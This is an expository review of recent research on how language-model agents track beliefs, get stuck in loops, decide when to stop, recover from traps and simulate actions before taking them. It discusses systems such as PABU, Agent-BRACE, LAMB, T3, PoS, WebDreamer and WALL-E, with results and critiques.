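Lidayan and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 40 tasks in each of five settings, including Wordle, Twenty Questions and diagnosing a customer's faulty device. By step 20, the written beliefs were on average 21%, 27% and 52% as long as the full histories, respectively. Where success rates were similar, R1 used 24% fewer reasoning tokens per step with beliefs than with the full history, despite the extra call, while Gemini used 48% more. R1 used fewer because, when given the full history,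 it began each step by reconstructing its situation.

But success often fell, by up to 50% for DeepSeek V3, 58% for R1 and 17% for Gemini. To find out why, Lidayan and colleagues also had the models write beliefs while keeping the history. Where success had dropped a lot, this generally worked better than keeping only the beliefs, so much of the harm came from discarding the history rather than from writing beliefs.

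### Errors that outlast their evidence

Some of the written beliefs left out facts, and others contained errors, which the models then carried into later steps. One example comes from Mastermind, in which the player guesses a four-digit code and learns only how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in the wrong place. The secret code was 4518, and R1's belief allowed twelve codes, all beginning with 45. R1 guessed 4517 and learned that three digits were in the right place and none in the wrong place. Three of the twelve codes fit that result: 4518, 4527 and 4537.

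R1 then cited the result of a guess it had never made and concluded that the last digit must be 7. Its new belief allowed only 4527 and 4537 and listed 1 and 8 as excluded, which ruled out the true code.

If the agent tries 4527 next, it will learn that only two digits are right. That result rules out 4537, so no code remains that fits the agent's belief. The agent can tell that its belief contains an error, but not where. Its list of excluded digits correctly includes 6 and wrongly includes 8, and the two entries look the same. With the full history, it could check each exclusion against its earlier guesses. Lidayan and colleagues found that models did correct themselves after contradictory observations, but sometimes too late to win.

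An omission can be harder to notice than an error. Suppose a user tells the agent at the start to ask before deleting anything, and the agent leaves out this instruction when it rewrites its belief. No later observation will contradict the shorter text.

Lidayan and colleagues reduced these losses through training. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the final result, and that reward gives little information about which rewrite lost a fact. They therefore had the model write extra versions of each belief from the same inputs and graded each version separately. For a game about opening a three-character lock, a program computed which characters were still possible in each position and gave a belief full marks only if it matched exactly. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 9.7 wrong guesses per game after training with the full history, 10.8 with an ungraded belief, and 9.0 with a graded one.

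That grader needs the correct belief, which is seldom available outside a game. For a programming task in which the agent questions a simulated user, Lidayan and colleagues graded each belief by how well the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply from it. The resulting programs passed 51.9% of tests with the full history, 47.9% with a graded belief and 45.5% with an ungraded one, so grading closed less than half of the gap.

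They also rewarded agents for keeping beliefs short. This saved memory with little loss of accuracy on a test that required answering up to 16 questions, but one printed example contains an apparent error. The question compares the heights of buildings at 200 West Street and 888 7th Avenue, but the belief mentions one at 110 West 7th Street. The belief no longer shows which address the agent's evidence was about.

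Agents can also limit such errors by rewriting less. *PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to keep selected observations and discard the rest. In a single call at each step, the model decides whether to save the last observation, describes its current stage of the task, and chooses an action. It also keeps a list of the actions it has tried in that stage. The agent completed 81.0% of tasks across eight environments, in 9.5 steps on average. Jiang and colleagues call this record a belief state but say that it doesn't estimate probabilities.

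### Marking how sure the agent is of each claim

A summary that reads "the key is in the living room" doesn't show whether the agent saw the key there or guessed. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate belief model to write a list of short claims and mark each with one of seven labels. A second model, the policy, uses the goal, this list and the latest observation to choose an action.

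| Label | When the belief model should use it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The agent observed it this turn |
| Almost certain | The agent observed it earlier, and nothing has contradicted it since |
| Probable | The goal or a strong pattern suggests it |
| Possible | The agent hasn't visited the place but has some reason to believe it |
| Unlikely | The agent has searched nearby and found no support for it |
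| Doubtful | Some evidence contradicts it |
| Unknown | There is no evidence |

The first two labels separate what the agent sees now from what it saw earlier. They account for change only crudely, since an observation from one step ago gets the same label as one from fifty steps ago.

Singh and colleagues first trained the belief model on examples by GPT-5.4 mini, then trained both models together by reinforcement learning. The policy earned a reward for completing the task. The belief model also earned rewards for accuracy and for using a range of labels. One of its rewards measures how well it updated its claims after an observation:

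reward = new facts added / (new facts added + new facts missed) × (1 − stale claims / all claims)

A stale claim here is one that the new observation contradicts but the model left unchanged. If the model adds three of four new facts and leaves two stale claims in a list of ten, its reward is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Another language model counts the new facts and stale claims.

The agents trained on text adventures of up to 15 turns, then played harder games of up to 100 turns. The table gives average success rates across three kinds of game.

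| Version | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-BRACE | 72.8% | 79.3% |
| Only the labels "confirmed" and "unknown" | 68.3% | 65.3% |
| Seven labels, but training only for the policy | 51.3% | 56.7% |
| Plain summary, with training only for the policy | 39.4% | 45.3% |
| Full history, no written belief, trained by reinforcement learning | 58.3% | 74.0% |

Singh and colleagues emphasise that the full system beat the plain summary by more than 30 points, but that gap includes the effect of training the belief model. When neither version trained that model alongside the policy, the labelled belief beat the plain summary by about 12 points, which better indicates what the labels add. The system's advantage over the full history also didn't hold everywhere. In the cooking games, Qwen3-4B succeeded 69.0% of the time with Agent-BRACE and 75.5% with the full history.

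According to the language-model judge, at least 95% of claims labeled "confirmed" and 91% of those labeled "almost certain" were true. Singh and colleagues also report that the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if not), fell from 0.40 to 0.28 during a game. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, so even 0.28 is worse than that, although they describe the result as better than chance.

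Part of the poor score comes from the conversion of labels to numbers, which treated "unknown" as a probability of about zero, although a lack of evidence doesn't make a claim false. Early on, 68% of the claims marked "unknown" were true. Those claims score 0.68 on average with a probability of zero, but would score 0.25 with a probability of 50% (lower is better).

BeliefMem, another system from 2026, attaches probabilities to whole conclusions. Kumar and colleagues describe it as storing competing conclusions together and updating their probabilities as evidence arrives.

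### Several hypotheses in hidden vectors

Written alternatives take up space, and a model that has to shorten its belief may drop the less likely ones. *LAMB* (Ding, Li and colleagues, October 2026) replaces the written belief with vectors, lists of numbers that the model processes directly. One shared vector stores what the agent has learned so far. Eight others, each with a weight, represent different hypotheses about what the agent hasn't seen. For example, the shared vector might record that the laptop is not on the dresser, while other vectors represent the possibilities that it is on the bed, in a drawer or on a shelf.

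After each action, the system compares how well the hypotheses predicted the result. If ℓ_i is the logarithm of the probability that hypothesis i gave to the result, its evidence signal is

ε_i = ℓ_i − average of ℓ over all hypotheses

Suppose the bed and drawer hypotheses are the only two, and the agent opens the drawer and doesn't find the laptop. If this result had a probability of 0.9 under the bed hypothesis and 0.1 under the drawer hypothesis, their signals are +1.10 and −1.10. An exact belief update would multiply their weights by 0.9 and 0.1 and rescale them. LAMB instead uses the signals to update the hypothesis vectors with a learned function, then computes new weights with a learned scoring function, so the weights need not equal the true probabilities.

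The next table shows Ding and colleagues' results. The scores are success rates for ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, progress through subgoals for BabyAI, and progress through achievements for Crafter, a survival game.

| System | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | BabyAI | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMB | 92.5 | 83.5 | 89.6 | 58.6 |
| PABU | 86.5 | 61.5 | 89.6 | 32.3 |
| Agent-BRACE | 30.5 | 28.0 | 71.7 | 7.0 |
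| BeliefMem | 6.0 | 1.5 | 57.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with full history, trained on these games | 62.5 | 40.5 | 81.8 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash with full history, no training on these games | 97.5 | 72.5 | 86.3 | 50.9 |

LAMB's lead over the trained version of Qwen3-8B is impressive because LAMB is built on the same model. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than LAMB in ALFWorld simply by reading its full history, although Ding and colleagues claim that LAMB decisively outperforms leading commercial models. Ding and colleagues ran the rival systems themselves, and their score for Agent-BRACE in ALFWorld is close to the 30.7% that Singh and colleagues report.

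Removing the hypothesis vectors lowered LAMB's ALFWorld score from 92.5% to 86.0%, and removing the whole belief from the policy's input lowered it to 80.0%. Most of the score therefore came from training the policy on ALFWorld. With twelve vectors not divided into shared evidence and hypotheses, the score was 46.5%, much worse than with no belief.

LAMB's main benefit in ALFWorld was fewer useless actions, which made up 16.4% of its actions and 34.1% of PABU's. About a fifth of PABU's actions repeated something that had recently failed, even though Jiang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by giving it a list of its attempts. Ding and colleagues suggest that a written memory tends to record that the agent did something but not whether it worked. LAMB never repeated a recently failed action, although it reinspected things it had already seen. In ScienceWorld, however, PABU had the lower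 rate of useless actions, 4.7% compared with LAMB's 9.5%.

Training LAMB required a simulator that revealed the true state of each game, and an office or a website can't provide that. People also can't read LAMB's vectors. Someone reading R1's Mastermind belief can see that it excludes the digit 8 and ask why, but a similar error in LAMB would appear only as different numbers in a vector.

### Calculating the belief in a separate program

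Another approach is to have a separate program update the belief. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, describe a program that applies the standard update formula and shows the language model only the resulting probabilities. They tested it on a puzzle in which the agent must work out which of two doors hides a tiger, and on a simulated cyberattack. They report that, compared with six other methods, it improved the agents' results, the accuracy of their probabilities and the consistency of their decisions.

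They also prove that the correct belief is all an agent needs to make the best decision, but they don't prove that a language model will make that decision. The program needs a complete and correct model of the environment, and the update is easy to get wrong. An earlier version of their algorithm omitted the prediction step, and they point out that this omission gives an incorrect belief whenever the state can change.

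In September 2026, Kumar and colleagues used separate programs to test whether a language-model agent acts better when it can consult an accurate belief. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-14B and Claude Sonnet 4.6, without further training, each as both a ReAct and a ReflAct agent. For ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and BabyAI, they wrote programs that read the observations and recorded where the agent was, what it held and what it had searched. The programs also kept a probability for each place the target object could be. The agent could query the programs with a question such as "where is the mug?" and receive a ranked list of places without using one of its limited actions.

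Each agent played with no help, with belief queries, with WALL-E (a program that checks whether a proposed action is possible), and with both. The combination improved on the unaided agent in every case and was generally better than either method alone. Sonnet 4.6 was already close to the maximum in ScienceWorld and ALFWorld, so belief queries helped it substantially only in BabyAI. WALL-E made little difference to Sonnet there, probably because Sonnet rarely attempted impossible actions. Kumar and colleagues ran the two smaller models three times but did not do the same for Sonnet, so Sonnet's smaller gains are less certain.

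To test whether a good memory was enough, they removed the probabilities for unseen objects and kept everything else. When the agent asked about a mug it hadn't found, the program replied only that nobody had observed it yet. This memory helped Llama and Qwen in some settings, but the full belief consistently helped more.

A further test compared knowing which places were possible with knowing how likely each one was. In the ordinary game, all permitted places are equally likely, so the probabilities add almost nothing to a list of those places. Kumar and colleagues therefore changed ALFWorld so that objects appeared in some places much more often than in others. The probability of the k-th most likely place was proportional to 1/k^1.25. With five places, the probabilities would be about 0.50, 0.21, 0.13, 0.09 and 0.07. An agent that searches from most to least likely needs 2.0 visits on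 average, compared with 3 in a random order.

The results fit this arithmetic. Agents that received only a shuffled list of possible places eventually completed about as many tasks as agents that also received the probabilities, but needed more actions.

### Better bookkeeping or extra knowledge?

The programs organised what the agent had seen and also contained rules about where the game places objects, which the unaided agent didn't have. In one ALFWorld task, Sonnet had to heat an egg that was in the garbage can. With only WALL-E to help, it used all 30 of its actions searching places that included shelves, cabinets, drawers and stove burners. The game never puts eggs in some of those places, but the agent couldn't have learned this from its observations. With belief queries, it received a list of permitted places, tried the more sensible ones first, queried again, and found the egg.

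This example shows that Sonnet can use a fact about the game, not that it is bad at tracking its own search. The comparison with memory has the same weakness, because the memory version also lacked the placement rules. A fairer test would give every agent the list of permitted places at the start, then have one group track its own search while the other consulted the program. In the test with uneven probabilities, both versions had the same list, but only one had information about which places were more likely in the modified game.

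The objection also applies to Sonnet's gain in BabyAI, where the program included the facts that the room measured six squares by six and that the game never placed the target within two squares of the start. These facts may explain some of the gain. However, the program also kept a map of what the agent had seen, and a map should help more in a game that shows only part of the room at a time.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their programs are written by hand for each game and that they have not shown how to learn accurate beliefs in realistic settings. One difficulty is that realistic settings change. Once the agent has found a place empty, their ALFWorld program never puts that place back on its list of possible locations, which is correct only in a house where nobody else moves things.

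## Agents that keep acting without getting closer to the goal

An agent can have an accurate record of its situation and still act unproductively for the rest of its task. For example, an agent searching for a mug might correctly note that a cabinet is empty, but then open the same cabinet again and again. In *Beyond Memory*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use the term "belief trapping" for cases where an agent keeps acting but makes no meaningful progress towards its goal.

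An agent that keeps acting without getting closer to its goal may follow one of three patterns. It may change nothing, as when it keeps opening the same empty cabinet. It may repeat a cycle, such as picking up a plate, putting it back and picking it up again. Or it may drift, changing things that don't matter to the goal, such as rearranging a shelf when it should be looking for a mug.

Agents repeat themselves partly because a failed action often gives the model nothing new to respond to. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) describes an agent that had to open a mechanical lockbox. When it tried to move a stuck joint, the box did not change, so the next observation was the same as the last and gave the model no reason to try something else. *TIDE* (2026) found high rates of looping in most of the models it tested. Larger models looped less, and more looping was associated with worse performance.

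### Patience, traps and impossible tasks

An agent can make progress even during a long search. If an object is equally likely to be in any of 25 places in a kitchen, an agent that has found 12 of them empty has made progress at every step, because only 13 places remain and the probability of each has risen from 4% to 7.7%. An agent that opened the same empty cabinet 12 times would still have 24 places to search. Both agents have failed 12 times, so counting failures isn't enough to determine whether an agent is making progress.

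It is harder to judge how long an agent should keep trying when its source of information is unreliable, since a search tool that returns an irrelevant page may answer the next query properly. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* tested agents with a search tool that recovered after one to three failures in some runs and never recovered in others. The program running the agent could also make it answer from memory after it had judged five results in a row useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five in a row useless on 284 questions. When the program did not intervene, the agent stopped searching and answered on only one of those questions. When the program made it answer, it got 114 right.

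Showing three small models a running count of their useless results did not make them use that count to decide when to stop. Enforcing a limit of five useless results raised success with a failing tool for every model, including Claude Sonnet 5, which went from 40% to 51% on a sample of 100 questions. That limit suited tools that recovered within three failures, but it would stop an agent too early if its tool took longer to recover.

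Agents sometimes attempt tasks that are impossible with the tools they have. To test this, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, had three leading models complete ordinary tasks, then removed the tools that all three had used. People checked 283 of the resulting tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible. The tested models had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting. GPT-5.5 wrongly went ahead with 23.5% of the impossible tasks, and Qwen3.5-9B with 73.9%.

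A stuck agent should try something different, but an agent with an impossible task should stop and report why. An agent that stops by mistake gives up a task it could have completed. The agent program in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* (2026) therefore ends a task as infeasible only if the model gives a reason and supporting findings, such as a missing file.

### How a trap forms, and what it does to training

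Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, offer a theory of how agents become trapped and a training method, T3, based on it. They consider an agent that asks questions to discover a fixed hidden state s*, such as a secret number. If b(s*) is the probability that the agent gives to the truth, its distance from the truth is

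Ψ(b) = −log b(s*)

Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth. For the mug, Ψ starts at log 25 = 3.2 and falls to log 13 = 2.6 after the agent has searched 12 places and found them empty. When DeepSeek R1 excluded the correct code in Mastermind, its written belief gave that code zero probability, which makes Ψ infinite.

An ideal reasoner learns something from each useful observation, up to a limit. A language model also makes errors when it updates its belief, and Zou and colleagues assume that these errors grow with Ψ, so that a model far from the truth also updates badly. Beyond some threshold, the expected error is larger than anything the next observation can teach, and then

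E[Ψ_{t+1} | b_t] ≥ Ψ_t

The agent therefore gets no closer to the truth on average. Zou and colleagues call this the belief-trap region and say an agent can't leave it. Their inequality doesn't establish that, because it concerns an average, and one lucky observation could bring Ψ back below the threshold. The assumption about growing errors is also hard to test, since nobody can read a model's belief directly. Zou and colleagues checked it on a film-preference task, replacing Ψ with the distance between the model's stated estimate and the user's true preferences. More than 150,000 samples fitted the assumption.

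Trapped runs also distort reinforcement learning when the only reward comes at the end of a run. Suppose an agent asks a useful question, which raises the training program's estimate of the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6, but then becomes trapped and fails. In a simplified calculation, the question's credit is the final reward minus the earlier estimate, 0 − 0.4 = −0.4, so training discourages the question. If the program cuts the run where the trap begins, the credit is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2.

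Zou and colleagues also try to prove when this reversal must happen. For long tasks, their condition is

κρ > Δ / L

where κρ is the least amount by which the estimate falls, on average, at each trapped step, L is the number of trapped steps, and Δ is the number of steps between the question and the trap. This condition can never hold. The estimate lies between 0 and 1, so it can't fall by more than 1 in total, which means that κρ × L is at most 1, while Δ is at least 1. The measurements are better evidence than the theorem. In failed runs, early steps received less credit when the useless stretch was longer, and cutting that stretch raised their credit.

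### The cut-off rule and its results

The ideal place to cut a training run depends on Ψ and a threshold that nobody can measure. T3 instead ends the run when the set of remaining possibilities shrinks by no more than a chosen minimum at each of k consecutive steps. Zou and colleagues adapted this rule to each task.

| Task | When T3 ends the run |
|---|---|
| Guess a number from hints | The agent guesses a number that earlier hints ruled out |
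| Identify hidden logic circuits | Three queries in a row eliminate no candidate |
| Explain a strange story by asking yes-or-no questions | Five answers in a row are "unknown" |
| Estimate a user's film preferences | The estimate moves away from the true preferences twice in a row |

In experiments that trained Qwen2.5-7B with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, the gains varied widely. With PPO, accuracy on the circuits rose from 61.7% to 77.8%. With GRPO, success at guessing numbers rose from 61.3% to 91.4%, but the score for film preferences rose only from 51.7% to 52.3%. With GSPO, accuracy at recommending films rose from 14.7% to 55.7%.

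Some of the benefit came from shorter runs. When the program ended circuit runs at random, with a 10% chance at each step, PPO's accuracy reached 69.0%, nearly half the gain from T3. A 50% chance reduced accuracy to 13.2%, because most runs ended before the agent had learned anything useful. The rule for ending film-preference runs requires the correct answer, but a version based only on whether the model's estimate had stopped changing did about as well.

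T3 operates only during training. If the trained agent gets stuck while working for a user, T3 does nothing to help it.

### Ending an exhausted search

Kausik, Swaminathan and Kallus (2026), in *The Context Gathering Decision Process*, add an exhaustion gate, a short program that runs while the agent works. It compares each search query with recent ones by dividing the number of words two queries share by the total number of distinct words in the two. "Blue mug kitchen" and "blue mug cupboard" share two of four words, so they score 0.5. The program also calculates what share of the retrieved passages is new to the agent. If the queries stay similar and bring in little new text for several rounds, the program ends the search and makes the model answer from its notes.

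In a test on questions about code, the gate reduced one search agent's token use by 39% and raised its accuracy by 16.2 points. Across three sets of questions, it raised the average accuracy of three search agents by 1.1 to 6.9 points. Asking the language model whether its search had stalled worked less well. With a cautious prompt, the agent used 159% more tokens than with no gate, and with a neutral prompt, it stopped too early and lost 5 points of accuracy. Kausik and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini as the agent, so newer models may be better at judging whether a search has stalled.

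The gate is well suited to an agent that repeats itself, but it can miss drift, because an agent that reads one irrelevant page after another keeps finding new text. Its only response is to stop.

### Getting a running agent unstuck

Progression of States (PoS), a system from Luo and colleagues in October 2026, tries to help a stuck agent make progress again. Like other systems with a written belief, it has the agent act from a record of the present situation, but it also checks each change to that record and monitors progress. The same language model acts, updates the record and checks it, in separate calls.

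1. The model records the entities that matter to the task, their states and the relations between them. In the kitchen, these might be the mug, the fact that it is dirty, and its place on the countertop. Each state and relation carries a source and a level of confidence.
2. The model lists what it still has to learn, such as where the mug is, and what it still has to do, such as washing it. It works on one of these gaps at a time.
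3. The agent acts, reads the result and drafts an update to the record.
4. A checker looks for contradictions within the draft, such as a microwave that is both open and closed, and for claims that conflict with the evidence. The agent weighs the checker's objections against the evidence and revises the draft.
5. A program calculates a health score from the last eight steps.
6. If the score is low, the program identifies the pattern and adds constraints to the agent's next prompt.

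The checker can catch an update that contradicts an observation. But it uses the same model as the agent, so it may overlook the same errors. Self-review in general has this weakness.

### The health score

The score combines three quantities:

- P is the share of the gaps open at the start of the eight steps that stayed open throughout. The program calculates it separately for things to learn and things to do.
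- S is the share of steps that made no progress.
- R measures recurrence. The program compares the part of the record relevant to the current gap with its version one, two, three or four steps earlier, and uses the interval with the highest share of matches.

The health score is

H = 1 − max[P × max(S, R)]

where the outer maximum is over the two kinds of gap. Suppose the agent still doesn't know where the mug is after eight steps, so P = 1. Six of the eight steps made no progress, so S = 0.75. The record matched its version from two steps earlier in three of six comparisons, so R = 0.5. Then

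H = 1 − 1 × 0.75 = 0.25

PoS treats a score of 0.25 or lower as a trap, so this agent barely qualifies. If one more step had made progress, S would have been 0.625 and H 0.375, which is above the threshold.

Because the formula multiplies by P, it doesn't penalize an agent for searching patiently. An agent that rules out a new cupboard at every step also has P = 1, but S and R are both zero, so H = 1. If the formula instead took the largest of P, S and R, it would classify this agent as trapped just because it hadn't found the mug yet.

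The score is reliable only if progress is measured well. In tasks such as ALFWorld, the checker decides whether each step made progress. In diagnosis, a program counts any large enough change in the agent's confidence as progress, even if the agent has become more confident in a wrong answer. H can therefore be high while Ψ is rising. A low score also doesn't show whether the agent is trapped or the task is impossible. PoS has no rule for giving up, so unless the agent stops on its own, the system keeps trying to rescue it until no actions are left.

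### Matching the recovery to the pattern

| Pattern | How the program recognises it | Constraint on the next action |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The record is almost the same as one step earlier | Avoid the action that had no effect |
| Cycle | The relevant part of the record recurs in at least 75% of comparisons, at an interval of two to four steps | Break one of the repeated transitions |
| Irrelevant change | The record has changed, but the part relevant to the current gap has not | Return to the current gap |

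A further constraint depends on what the agent has failed to do. It must look for evidence that helps distinguish between the remaining explanations if it needs to learn something, or make a change that matters to the task if it needs to accomplish something. When no pattern fits, the program gives a general instruction to recover.

In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, an agent running Kimi-K3 had to explain why a shop's inventory service was slow. It couldn't tell whether the service was waiting for a database or was slowed by its own processing, and further searches of the logs didn't help. At step 22, PoS detected a lack of change and prompted the agent to seek evidence that would distinguish between the two explanations. After three more actions that achieved little, the agent found that processor activity had risen during the incident. It then submitted the right diagnosis, a memory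 problem in the inventory service. Luo and colleagues note that the processor data alone did not prove this diagnosis.

### Results

Luo and colleagues compared PoS with an agent that read its raw history and with four other ways of managing context. They used ALFWorld and three other benchmarks. LOCA-Bench has office tasks such as checking invoices, RCA-100 has 103 faults in computer systems, and in ClinDiag the agent asks about a patient's history and test results before it names a disease. The table gives success rates for two of the three models.

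| Test | Qwen3.7-Plus, raw history | Qwen3.7-Plus, best rival | Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS | GLM-5.3, raw history | GLM-5.3, best rival | GLM-5.3, PoS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.7 | 72.4 | 88.8 | 93.3 | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| LOCA-Bench | 43.6 | 52.6 | 56.4 | 62.9 | 65.9 | 70.9 |
| RCA-100 | 24.3 | 28.2 | 38.8 | 32.0 | 40.8 | 49.5 |
| ClinDiag | 38.9 | 41.9 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 46.2 | 52.2 |

PoS also scored highest on all four tests with Kimi-K3. Its advantage in ALFWorld depended heavily on the model. With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS won 35 more of the 134 games than raw history did. GLM-5.3 already won 125 games with raw history, so PoS could add little. With PoS, it won 130, two more than with the best rival method, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

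A correct answer on RCA-100 names both the faulty component and the type of fault. With Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS improved only the agent's identification of the fault type, which was right in 39.8% of cases, up from 26.2% with raw history. The agent found the right component in 68.0% of cases, compared with 68.9% with raw history. In many of the remaining ClinDiag errors, the agent had received the right information but lacked the medical knowledge to interpret it.

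Both the checker and the recovery rules contributed. Without the checker, Qwen3.7-Plus's success in ALFWorld fell from 88.8% to 73.9%, and without trap detection and recovery it fell to 73.1%. With GLM-5.3, the version without recovery scored 92.5%, slightly below the score with raw history, so a checked record alone did not improve that model's results. In ClinDiag, removing the checker lowered scores by at most 0.7 points, while removing recovery lowered them by 2.7 to 4.0.

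The patterns also differed between tests. Cycles were most common in ALFWorld and drift was most common in RCA-100, while 78% of traps in ClinDiag involved no change. With Qwen3.7-Plus, recovery matched to the pattern worked better on all four tests than a general instruction to recover. But models that were trapped less often weren't always more accurate. On RCA-100, PoS detected traps in 74% of Kimi-K3's runs and 53% of GLM-5.3's, yet Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate.

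### How much of the gain came from extra computation?

On RCA-100 with Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS used 1.8 million tokens per case, 5.06 times as many as the agent with raw history. The part of the system that chose actions used 21% fewer tokens than that agent, but updating the record took about 697,000 tokens and checking it another 822,000.

All the methods had the same limit on actions, but Luo and colleagues did not give any other method as many tokens as PoS. With the tokens from one PoS run, the agent with raw history could have attempted each case five times, with some randomness in its choices, and submitted its most common diagnosis, or it might have investigated for longer. Without such a comparison, it is unclear how much of the rise from 24.3% to 38.8% came from the design of PoS and how much from the extra computation.

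Other studies have also compared agents at similar token use. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) let a plain web agent take more steps, so that it used about as many tokens as agents with added memory. *GainCtrl* (2026) used the same token limit to compare methods for deciding when an agent should stop making new attempts.

Luo and colleagues come closest to controlling for extra computation in their test of PoS without trap detection and recovery. That version used 91% as many tokens as the full system and solved 35 of the 103 cases, compared with 40. The difference in tokens seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in cases solved, which is some evidence that the recovery rules themselves help, although five cases is a small margin. The same version solved ten more cases than the raw-history baseline but used 4.6 times as many tokens, so this comparison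 doesn't separate the benefit of the checked record from the benefit of extra computation.

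## Simulating an action before taking it

PoS steps in only after an agent has wasted several steps, and by then the agent may have done something it can't undo, such as buying a non-refundable ticket. Simulation lets an agent judge an action beforehand. The agent lists a few candidate actions, predicts what each would do, carries out the one with the best predicted result, and then looks at what really happened. If f predicts the outcome of action a after observation o, and V scores an outcome against the goal, the agent chooses

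a* = the candidate a with the highest V(f(o, a))

Researchers often call f a world model. It serves the same purpose as the transition function T in the belief-state update, but the agent applies it to actions it hasn't taken yet.

### What a simulator can predict

| Form of simulation | What it tells an agent about putting a mug in the coffee machine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next state | What the kitchen will be like afterwards | The prediction may contain invented details |
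| Predicting validity | Whether the command will work | An action can work and still be a bad idea |
| Running a copy of the environment | What happens in an identical kitchen | A copy is seldom available, and it goes out of date |

A programmer can copy a project folder and run the tests in the copy, but an agent can't copy an airline's booking system or the person who will read its email. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) distinguishes world models that generate possible futures from those that screen actions the agent has already proposed.

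### Predicting the next web page

*Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can predict what an action does to a web page. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other models saw a page and an action, then had to choose which of two similar pages would result. They were right 54.75% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Knowing the outcomes did help GPT-4o choose an action. It picked the right one out of ten in 53% of cases, and in 73% when it also saw the page each action would lead to.

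Chae and colleagues therefore trained a separate model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, to make the predictions.

1. An agent running GPT-4o-mini attempted 870 invented tasks on WebArena's simulated websites. This produced about 14,000 examples of a page, an action and the page that followed.
2. A program compared the two pages and listed what the action had added, deleted or updated. A language model turned the list into a short description.
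3. The new model learned to predict this description from the task, the page and the action.

When the agent works on a task, it samples several possible actions. The trained model describes the likely effect of each, and another model scores the descriptions. Simulating actions this way raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%. Another agent, which tried actions on the real site and then backtracked, reached 19.2%, but it took 748 seconds per task, compared with 140 for the simulating agent.

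The next table comes from a smaller test with 200 tasks and GPT-4o-mini.

| What the scoring model received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The actions, with no predictions | 18.0% |
| Predictions from an untrained model | 17.5% |
| Predictions of the whole page from a trained model | 14.5% |
| Predictions of the changes from a trained model | 22.0% |

Only the last version beat scoring the actions without any simulation, and its lead amounts to eight tasks.

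Untrained models did better in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). In its planner, WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes actions, drops the irrelevant ones and describes the effect of each remaining action. It then scores each imagined result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 otherwise. WebDreamer averages several scores for each action, takes the one with the highest average, and plans again from the real page that results. The table gives success rates in percent.

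| Agent | VisualWebArena | Online-Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| Simulation by GPT-4o | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| Simulation by Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| Simulation by Dreamer-7B, the same model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Trying actions on the site and backtracking | 26.2 | – | – |

Online-Mind2Web and Mind2Web-Live use real websites, where an agent can't undo an order by backtracking. Each of these tests had only about 100 tasks, so a difference of a few points means little. The results fit those of Chae and colleagues better than you would expect from the two papers' titles. A small untrained simulator gave no benefit in two of the three tests, and the untrained simulator that didn't help Chae and colleagues' agent was GPT-4o-mini, not GPT-4o.

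Part of the benefit comes from considering several actions. In *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026), GPT-4o completed 13.9% of tasks in a smaller version of WebArena when it chose actions directly, 21.8% when it proposed five and ranked them, and 28.5% when it also saw a predicted result for each. More than half of the gain therefore came without a simulator. The predictions came from a model trained to describe how the results of different actions differ. A judge using its descriptions could pick the right page out of two in 80.8% of cases. The figure was 47.8% when the same base model was trained on the same data to reproduce whole pages, probably because most of a page stays the same whatever the agent clicks.

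### Learning which actions will fail

WALL-E (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) focuses on predicting whether an action will succeed, which it learns from experience. Kumar and colleagues combined it with belief queries.

1. A language model predicts whether each of the agent's actions will succeed, and a program compares the predictions with what happened.
2. A language model reads the record and writes rules, for example that mining fails if the tool doesn't suit the material.
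3. The model turns the rules into code. A program discards the rules that make wrong predictions and keeps a small set that corrects as many of the model's mistakes as possible.
4. When the agent later proposes an action that breaks a rule, the rule overrides the model's prediction. The agent receives an explanation and a suggestion, and proposes something else.

In Minecraft, a building and survival game, the agent completed 37% of tasks without a simulator and 38% with a language model as its simulator. Adding the learned rules to the simulator raised the success rate to 69%. But an agent given the rules but no simulator reached 61%, so most of the improvement came from the rules.

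A later version, *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), adds a record of what each action requires and where things are. Zhou and colleagues tested it in Mars, a set of survival games that can defy common sense, for example by having cows shoot arrows. It scored 15.3% on average, compared with 8.3% for the original, but only 2.2% when the terrain, the survival rules and the requirements for making things had all changed at once. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the system's rules capture specific mechanisms but not more complex ones.

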